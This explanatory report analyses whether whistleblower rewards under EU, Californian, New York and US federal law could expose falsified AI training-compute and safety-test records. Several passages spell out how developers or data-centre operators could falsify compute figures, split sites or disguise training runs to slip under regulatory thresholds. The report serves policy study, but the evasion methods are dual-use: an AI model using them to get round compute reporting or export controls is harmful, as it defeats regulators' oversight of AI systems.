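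An inspector who compares the two estimates could expose a careless forger who changed only one. But if someone cut the recorded length of the run to 28 days and the recorded data to 14 trillion tokens, both methods would give about 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, and the records would agree as well as before. The engineers who kept the chips running for 30 days would know that the figures were wrong.

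### Wrong figures and honest disagreements

Two honest people can also get different totals for the same run. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Counting the repeated work can add about a third, which would raise the example from 1.04 × 10^25 to 1.38 × 10^25.

The rules also differ on which computation counts. A recital in the EU's AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, includes the computation used to produce synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by another model. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 for generating examples,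 its total is 1.1 × 10^25 under the European approach, but its lawyers could argue for 8 × 10^24 under the Californian one.

The European Commission's guidelines let a company choose its own method of estimating compute, provided it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

A compute figure becomes a false record when the person who supplies it knows it is untrue. An engineer who leaves out the synthetic data and says so in a note has at worst made a mistake about the law. If a manager sees a total of 1.04 × 10^25 and tells the engineer to find two days of compute to remove, the new figure is falsified, even though it is only 7% below the true one. An outsider could easily mistake the second case for the first. To prove falsification, an insider needs the earlier draft, the manager's message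 or the original log, because the size of the discrepancy proves very little.

### Which records the law requires

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Yes | From January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Must the developer report its compute? | Yes | No | No, though the regulator could add this |
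| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Reward for an insider | None | None | None |

Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. If the company deploys the model in the EU, it must then meet the Act's safety requirements unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A company just above the threshold can therefore avoid the work of meeting those requirements by reporting a slightly lower number.

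The company must also keep technical documentation covering its training compute, training time, energy use and data, and how it tested any model above the threshold. It gives this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The company writes both this documentation and the notification it files. The power supplier's measurements of energy use offer some independent evidence. An electricity bill might expose a company that hid half of its training, but probably not one that hid two days of it.

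OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance another way. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and that signatories should normally bring in independent evaluators for a new model. They help because they produce test results that the developer did not write, although they still depend on the developer for access.

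The Commission can fine a company for breaking these rules, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. Negligence is enough, so the Commission does not have to prove that anyone lied.

### California and New York ask about safety, not compute

SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but it does not require them to disclose how much they used. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model above the compute threshold. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model that gives details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more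 than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them.

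The most consequential lies under SB 53 would therefore be about tests and safeguards. The law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A false compute figure breaks this rule only if it makes one of those statements misleading. Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to run new tests whenever training compute doubles. An employee who understates compute to hide a doubling helps the company lie about its compliance. If the framework doesn't mention compute, the same change might not violate SB 53.

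The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that lied about its safety tests would break the law without facing the $1 million penalty. Only the state's attorney general can sue for that penalty, so a relator cannot sue if the attorney general doesn't.

A penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies that can incur it. In California, one false statement would cost a developer with $10 billion in turnover at most 0.01% of that turnover. In Europe, a developer with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €300 million, or 3%.

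California's legislature evidently saw that outsiders might struggle to check whom the law covers. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify them.

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026, mostly using the language of California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same threshold, the same way of counting compute and nearly the same ban on false statements. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and rules out private suits under the Act.

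Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it covers names, addresses and owners, not compute. False information can cost a company $1,000 for each day it goes uncorrected. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the New York regulator has broad power to write rules, unlike its Californian counterpart. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency, so it could plausibly ask for compute figures without a new law.

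DWT also warns that the federal government may challenge both state laws. President Trump has directed agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### No federal duty to keep or file these records

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports, including safety test results, from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

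His administration has since asked companies to cooperate instead. A June 2026 order asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review is voluntary, and officials gained no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In September the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

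The six companies that signed the accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have now agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are also voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor may discover that a test result is false, but the accord does not make the false result illegal.

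A general federal statute still makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to federal officials about a matter within their jurisdiction, and this can apply to information that a company volunteers. A company can avoid the risk of prosecution by leaving the information out.

Congress may yet create a duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit the inputs that companies use to develop frontier models. If compute were one of those inputs, companies would have a new reason to understate it. But the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by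 mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Who is protected in California

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. Their employer may not punish them for reporting if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The employer also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

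Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. This burden on the company matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite her case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation.

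An engineer who manages the chips and sees that someone has shortened a training log is probably not a covered employee under California's AI law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical, but credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

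California's older, general whistleblower statute fills much of the gap for false records, so "illusion" is too strong here. The statute protects any employee in the state who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of state or federal law, including SB 53. The chip engineer is therefore protected if the altered log supports a false statement that SB 53 prohibits. She has much less protection if no state or federal rule covers the false log, and she may need a lawyer to tell her which case applies.

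New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It lets members of the public, including insiders, report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't itself protect an insider who does. She would have to rely on the state's general employment law. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues single out New York's as the exception.

### A European record and a Californian witness

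Insiders can report violations of the AI Act through the AI Office's online tool. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who do so from retaliation. But according to Kodama and Chen, this protection applies to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, and many of the people who train the largest models work in California.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that her employer reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to the Commission when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. She can use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive probably does not cover her contract. California's general statute covers violations of state, federal and local rules, and a false notification to the Commission may not violate any of them. The model is far below SB 53's threshold, so that law would help her only if the company has also trained a model above the threshold and the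 false figure conceals a catastrophic risk.

If her employer signed the European code of practice, it promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. She might be able to rely on that promise, but a false compute figure may not count as such information. So the only one of these laws that requires a compute figure may do little to protect the people most likely to know that the figure is false.

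### The federal bill: compensation without a bounty

Fear of losing money already keeps some AI employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns.

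U.S. Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues responded with the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic. Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

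An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The U.S. Senate text provides for reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

Suppose an engineer on $500,000 a year reports a false test result, loses her job and spends two years out of work. If she won a retaliation case, she would receive $2 million, twice her lost pay, plus interest. This is generous, but if her employer did not retaliate, she would get nothing, however important the record was.

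The bill is also poorly suited to false compute records. No federal law requires a developer to report training compute. An employee who exposed a false figure would therefore usually have to connect it to a danger or a security lapse, or show that someone had broken some other federal law, for instance by giving the false figure to federal officials.

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in May 2025. Its supporters include 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the measure's best chance of a vote. The measure was still only a proposal when they wrote in August. If Congress passes neither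 version before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

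## Could existing or proposed bounties already reach a false AI record?

No AI law in force pays an insider for exposing a false record. But AI companies also sell shares, work for the federal government and depend on export-controlled chips, and other laws govern these activities. The SEC program and the False Claims Act cover companies in any industry. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report violations of export rules, including the rules on AI chips.

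| | Securities | Federal contracts | Export controls (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be false | A statement connected with buying or selling shares | A bill, or a record that supports one | Nothing, if the export itself was illegal; a false statement to the Commerce Department also counts |
| To whom it must matter | A reasonable investor | The agency that pays | The Commerce Department |
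| Where the reward comes from | Sanctions collected after an SEC case worth more than $1 million | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties | Fines collected |
| Usual share | 10% to 30% | 15% to 30% | 10% to 30% |

The case of the engineer in San Francisco is a useful test of all three. The engineer's employer reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to the European Commission, but the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

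### What an investor would care about

A false statement is material in securities law if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC does not have to prove that anybody lost money, and it can act against both listed companies and private companies that raise money from investment funds.

The SEC has already brought cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had exaggerated their use of the technology. They paid $225,000 and $175,000, so even a whistleblower who had reported both firms would have received no award. In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still required human help. The SEC imposed no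 fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

The case closest to a false technical record dates from April 2025, when the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping-app company Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to prosecutors, overseas contract workers completed them by hand, and the true automation rate was effectively zero. An employee with access to that figure would have had valuable information to report.

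In all four cases, the companies allegedly exaggerated their claims about AI. A developer close to a compute threshold has a motive to understate its compute when it reports to a regulator. The engineer's employer might give the European Commission the low figure and tell investors the true one, or an inflated one, because investors tend to like large training runs. The SEC would have no obvious case over a figure that the company sent only to the Commission. But the figure given to investors could still help the Commission check the one it received.

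The employer might mislead investors indirectly by telling them that it complies with AI safety laws. Whether investors would care depends on how likely and how large a penalty would be. Suppose the employer has €10 billion in turnover and is worth €300 billion, and the false figure creates a 5% chance of the maximum European fine, €300 million. The expected cost is €15 million, or 0.005% of the employer's value. A sensible investor could ignore that cost, but the false figure would still matter to the Commission because it determines whether the model has to meet the AI Act's safety requirements at all.

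A falsified safety test is a better candidate for an SEC award. If a company tells investors that its next flagship model passed its safety tests when staff know it failed, revealing the failure could delay the product on which the company's revenue forecasts depend. If the SEC collected $50 million over the lie, the insider who reported it would be due between $5 million and $15 million.

Insiders will have more statements of this kind to check as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A company that goes public must describe its business and risks in a prospectus, then report regularly to investors. Its employees also gain protection from retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But lawyers word these documents carefully,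 and one altered training log is unlikely to contradict a warning that models may behave unexpectedly.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

A reward also has little effect on an employee who believes she has signed away her right to it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about agreements OpenAI had asked its staff to sign. By their account, the agreements required employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure paperwork.

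The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. Later that month the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because its agreements barred employees from disclosing confidential information, with no exception for whistleblowers.

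Breaking this rule is itself a securities violation, so an insider could earn an award for reporting the agreement even if all the company's technical records were true. At an award rate of 30%, the insider would receive $3 million from a $10 million penalty, but nothing from a penalty the size of Monolith's.

### What the government would have to buy

The False Claims Act applies only where public money is involved. The best technical comparison for a false AI record is the case against Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines and agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines whose software had cybersecurity weaknesses, failed to build security properly into its product design, and falsely represented that the software met recognised standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director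 who had brought the qui tam suit, received $1.9 million, or 19% of the settlement. The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable.

The government contended that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anybody had hacked a machine. That matters for AI because an insider may discover a false safety test long before the model does any harm. If a developer certified to an agency that it had tested a model's resistance to hackers when it had not, a relator could make much the same argument as Lenore.

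The San Francisco engineer would still have to connect the certificate to a payment. An agency that buys a model for its staff may care about the model's security but not about whether training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations or 1.04 × 10^25. She would probably have no case unless a federal contract made that figure, or compliance with European law, relevant to payment.

She also could not easily argue that her employer cheated the public out of a fine. In *United States ex rel. Simoneaux v. E.I. duPont de Nemours* (2016), a worker alleged that the chemical company owed penalties for failing to report gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency and was concealing that debt. The Fifth Circuit rejected the theory because the government had not yet assessed any penalty, so the company owed nothing. A claim based on a lie to an AI regulator would face the same difficulty, and a fine under the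 EU's AI Act would not be owed to the United States.

Low contract prices are another obstacle. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that each federal agency could use OpenAI's ChatGPT for a year for $1. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. Suppose 50 agencies each paid $1 for a model whose safety certificate was false. Even if the model were worthless, the government would have lost $50. The Act would triple that to $150, and a relator with a 25% share would get $37.50.

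Penalties would help. At $10,000 for each of 50 false claims, before adjustment for inflation, they would come to $500,000 and raise her share to about $125,000. That is still a poor return on a lawsuit that may last five years, and few lawyers would take the case for a percentage of it. (She might argue that the government's loss includes the cost of checking every system in which it had used the model. The company would certainly dispute that.)

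Military work can be worth far more. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with ceilings of $200 million each. If the department paid one of them $20 million and a false test record made the product worth only half that, the loss would be $10 million, which triples to $30 million. If the government joined the case, the relator would get between $4.5 million and $7.5 million. The reward for exposing the same false test could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 or more, before penalties, depending on what the customer paid.

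### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

Export law depends much less on whether anyone lost money. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need a licence before they leave the country, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Export Control Reform Act forbids both unlicensed exports and false or misleading statements to the department. A reseller who names a Malaysian customer to the department while planning to send the chips to China breaks the law by making that statement, whatever the buyer paid.

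Under the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, a person whose original information led to a fine under that law could receive 10% to 30% of the amount collected. The bill defines original information much as the SEC does. Unlike the SEC program, it sets no minimum fine, so a $900,000 penalty could produce an award of up to $270,000. But it provides only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" pay, so a whistleblower's award is less certain.

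The bill would make foreigners eligible, which is essential because so much smuggling happens abroad. It would exclude federal employees acting as part of their jobs and people on any of three US sanctions and export blacklists. Only individuals could be whistleblowers, so a research firm that traced smuggled chips could not collect an award in its own name.

A whistleblower could report through a secure website or anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the department could require her to identify herself before it paid her. To qualify for an award, she would have to submit her information under penalty of perjury. Within 60 days, officials would have to decide whether her report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. They would also have to update her after 90 days and at least every 90 days after that, leaving out anything that might compromise the investigation.

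The 60-day limit covers only the first decision. The investigation must end within "a reasonable amount of time", and payment has no deadline. If too many reports arrive at once, that first review could also be rushed.

### A wait of 120 days

The bill restricts awards for people who learn of a violation through certain compliance, audit and accounting roles. Its exceptions are much the same as those in the SEC's rules. They cover obstruction of an investigation, significant financial harm, and cases where 120 days have passed since an internal report.

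These exceptions suit fraud against investors better than the export of chips. At a company that sells AI servers, the person who checks customers' identities is often the one who notices that a buyer is a front. If she discovers that servers are going to a foreign weapons laboratory, she might have to wait four months to keep her claim to an award, because the harm is serious but not financial. In that time, 10,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example could complete four training runs of 10^25 operations. She could give up the award and report at once, and the bill would still protect her from retaliation.

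The bill also excludes information a whistleblower obtained by committing a crime, but the same exceptions apply. Read literally, they could make someone who hacked into a company's files eligible if he told its chief lawyer what he had found and waited 120 days. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which supports the bill, suggests that the exceptions may be too broad here.

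### The House version

Representative Thomas Kean introduced a House bill in November 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June he offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Kean 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The table compares that amendment with what the Senate passed.

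| | Senate text, May 2026 | Kean's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an eligible whistleblower | Commerce "may" pay | Commerce "shall" pay |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Violations before the law took effect | No express rule | Covered, if the report comes afterwards |
| Penalty of perjury | Condition of an award | No such condition |
| Division of an award | Equal shares for people who report jointly | Commerce decides |
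| Updates | After 90 days, then every 90 | After 60 days, then every 180 |
| Employers who impede reports to Commerce | No express ban | Banned |
| Employee punished after telling only her employer | Protection uncertain | Protected |

Kean's text would make payment more certain in large cases and rule it out in small ones. Its ban on impeding reports resembles the SEC rule cited in the OpenAI complaint, and would matter if chip companies asked employees to sign agreements like those described in that complaint.

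The last row reflects a drafting problem in the Senate bill. The bill protects a whistleblower who reports to her employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary. Like Dodd-Frank, it may therefore fail to protect someone who reports only to her employer. The bill Kean first introduced, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, had already dealt with this by protecting people who had not yet told the department anything.

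### Two ways into law

The Senate passed its bill by unanimous consent, but the bill was then "held at the desk" in the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill-tracking page from that month. This means the House had received the bill but had not sent it to a committee or voted on it.

The defence bill offers another route because Congress passes one almost every year. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. An amendment can be offered without getting a vote, so the bill's passage does not establish that it included Kean's program. Senate Democrats had also blocked their chamber's version a week before the House vote to protest the war in Iran, and the House had arranged to attach a disputed voter identification measure. On November 17 a former congressman,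 Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to finish the bill without provisions that would hurt the AI chip industry.

Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the chip bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

### The argument for paying chip informants

Supporters of the bill argue that BIS has strong legal powers but very little information. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, noted that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald works at the institute that published the brief, so his paper and the brief are not independent assessments. Three smuggling operations reported in 2024 moved nearly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $230 million, to China.

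Their best example involves TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. More than 2.9 million of its AI chip components reached Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, through front companies. The authorities learned of this only after TechInsights, a research firm, took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work. By then the components had gone to China. An insider might have exposed the arrangement earlier, but someone at TSMC would first have had to realise that the front companies were acting for Huawei.

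The possible rewards are large. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. IAPS calculates that a $1 billion fine against TSMC could have earned a whistleblower $300 million. But by its figures, the median annual total of export penalties since 2011 was only $29 million. If whistleblowers had prompted every case in such a year, they would have shared between $2.9 million and $8.7 million.

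There is some evidence that people will report chip smuggling without a reward. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three men over AI servers worth $390 million after an anonymous tip. IAPS rightly treats this as a sign that insiders are willing to come forward, but it is weak evidence of how many more would do so for money.

### Fines that nobody can collect

Grunewald considers one objection more serious than the others. Many of the smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, with no US office and few assets. BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect a fine from them, and they may be unable to pay it, which was also the problem with the ambulance companies that overcharged Medicare. Suppose a reseller with $2 million in assets smuggles $100 million of servers. The fine could be $200 million, but BIS could collect at most $2 million, and the whistleblower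 would get at most $600,000. If the reseller closed before paying, the whistleblower would get nothing.

He answers that many of the companies involved are large or have a lot to lose in the United States. That is true of server makers and TSMC. So the program would work best against big firms that failed to check their customers, and worst against the people who set out to deceive those firms. An employee of the reseller may have the false paperwork, but the larger reward may go to someone at the company that accepted it.

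IAPS also worries that the program might tempt BIS to pursue unjust penalties for the revenue. BIS would keep the fines from whistleblower cases in a special fund, and the Senate text would let it spend that money on enforcement in general once it had paid all outstanding awards. IAPS would restrict the fund to awards and the cost of running the program. It also responds to the objection that BIS already has more leads than it can investigate, arguing that insiders' leads would be better than the existing ones and that the agency's funding rose by 23% for fiscal 2026. The first argument is plausible for an insider with documents, but a reward also attracts tips from other people.

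An existing bounty could already reach some false AI records. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can pay people who report money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people with information about illegal exports to use FinCEN's program. The Treasury or the Justice Department has to act before FinCEN can pay, so a fine from BIS alone does not qualify. Someone who reported a false export document with no link to sanctions or laundered money would get nothing from FinCEN.

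### What the November 2026 rule adds

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

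Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The chip in the earlier example performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000, and 750 such chips reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers data centres much smaller than those that train the largest models.

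The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also gives companies new reasons to keep records, and to falsify them. It requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. Data centres already serving customers for whom a licence is now required have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so an operator could try to pass off a training run as one.

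The rule adds together the chips in data centres that work as a unified whole. Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer, half of them at each of two sites. Each site scores 8 million, below the threshold, but together they score 16 million. If the operator told BIS that the sites were unconnected, a network technician would know it was false. Under the Senate bill, she could report it anonymously, whatever her nationality, and receive a share of any fine BIS collected. Until Congress passes the bill, her award would depend on the case also involving sanctions or money laundering.

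Other export conditions create similar records. Licence terms for certain chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the recipient to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. A false screening file could be evidence of a violation even if no chip had moved.

These are compute records, but they mainly show who used the chips and where. The San Francisco engineer knows of a false figure for how much computation went into a model, and a US company does not need an export licence to train a model in the United States. Her information might become relevant if her employer trained the model abroad. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A false report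 about those chips could break export law. If the report is accurate, it could expose a training log that understates the computation used.

Export law nearly covered her figure directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. These controls would have given developers a reason to understate training compute to BIS as well. The Trump administration never enforced them, and the November rule formally removed them.

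## Would a bounty bring out a false AI training or compute record?

Existing programs would mostly miss the San Francisco engineer's false compute figure, and some researchers have proposed a new program for AI. Beri and Baker want a single office to receive and investigate tips about the AI industry and to pay whistleblowers a share of any fine. They knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical.

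Such an office could expose a false record only if an insider knows the record is false and officials can confirm it. The false record must also carry a penalty that can be shared with the insider, and her share must be worth more to her than what she gives up by reporting.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied what motivated whistleblowers in 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, using interviews, news reports and academic studies to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

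At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly four in five of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made a first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% of the final reports went to an outsider.

Nearly all of the 30 whistleblowers had moral motives, but at least a third also bore a grudge, and money played a part in eight cases. That count may understate how well money could attract tips, because only four of the 30 had used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff, was the only one who may have been motivated by money alone.

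Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, but they all reported anyway. Both worries are probably stronger among people who stayed silent, whom the sample leaves out because it contains only successful reports. The sample also favours well-known whistleblowers. Only 13% sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers seldom end up on public lists. All the cases date from 2020 or earlier, before the EU, California or New York required any of the AI records described above.

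Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They recommend paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine, and setting fines high enough to cancel what a company gains by breaking the law. They would also ban retaliation, offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence, and let whistleblowers report anonymously to an office with good cybersecurity and enough staff. The office would publicise itself, seek endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

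They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10% to 30% unless fines are very large, because AI staff may give up well-paid careers in a small, close-knit industry. They caution that auditors may not need such a large incentive, since finding problems is already their job. They also caution that a very generous program might give companies an argument against other rules, such as mandatory audits, so legislators may do better to expand it gradually.

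Their argument for rewards relies mainly on economic models, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record. The 30 cases are better evidence of what whistleblowers suffer than of how many more people would report if they were paid.

### Who would know

An altered compute figure may have few witnesses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects. They treat whistleblower programs as one of six largely independent methods, alongside interviews with staff, intelligence work, and three kinds of technical monitoring of AI chips. (Mauricio Baker worked on both papers, so they are not independent endorsements.)

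They list the people who would know about each kind of violation. If a company falsely describes a training run, the witnesses include the engineers who carried it out and the managers who ordered the lie. If it hides a whole data centre, the witnesses also include builders, guards, maintenance crews, purchasing and finance staff, and the suppliers of chips and electricity.

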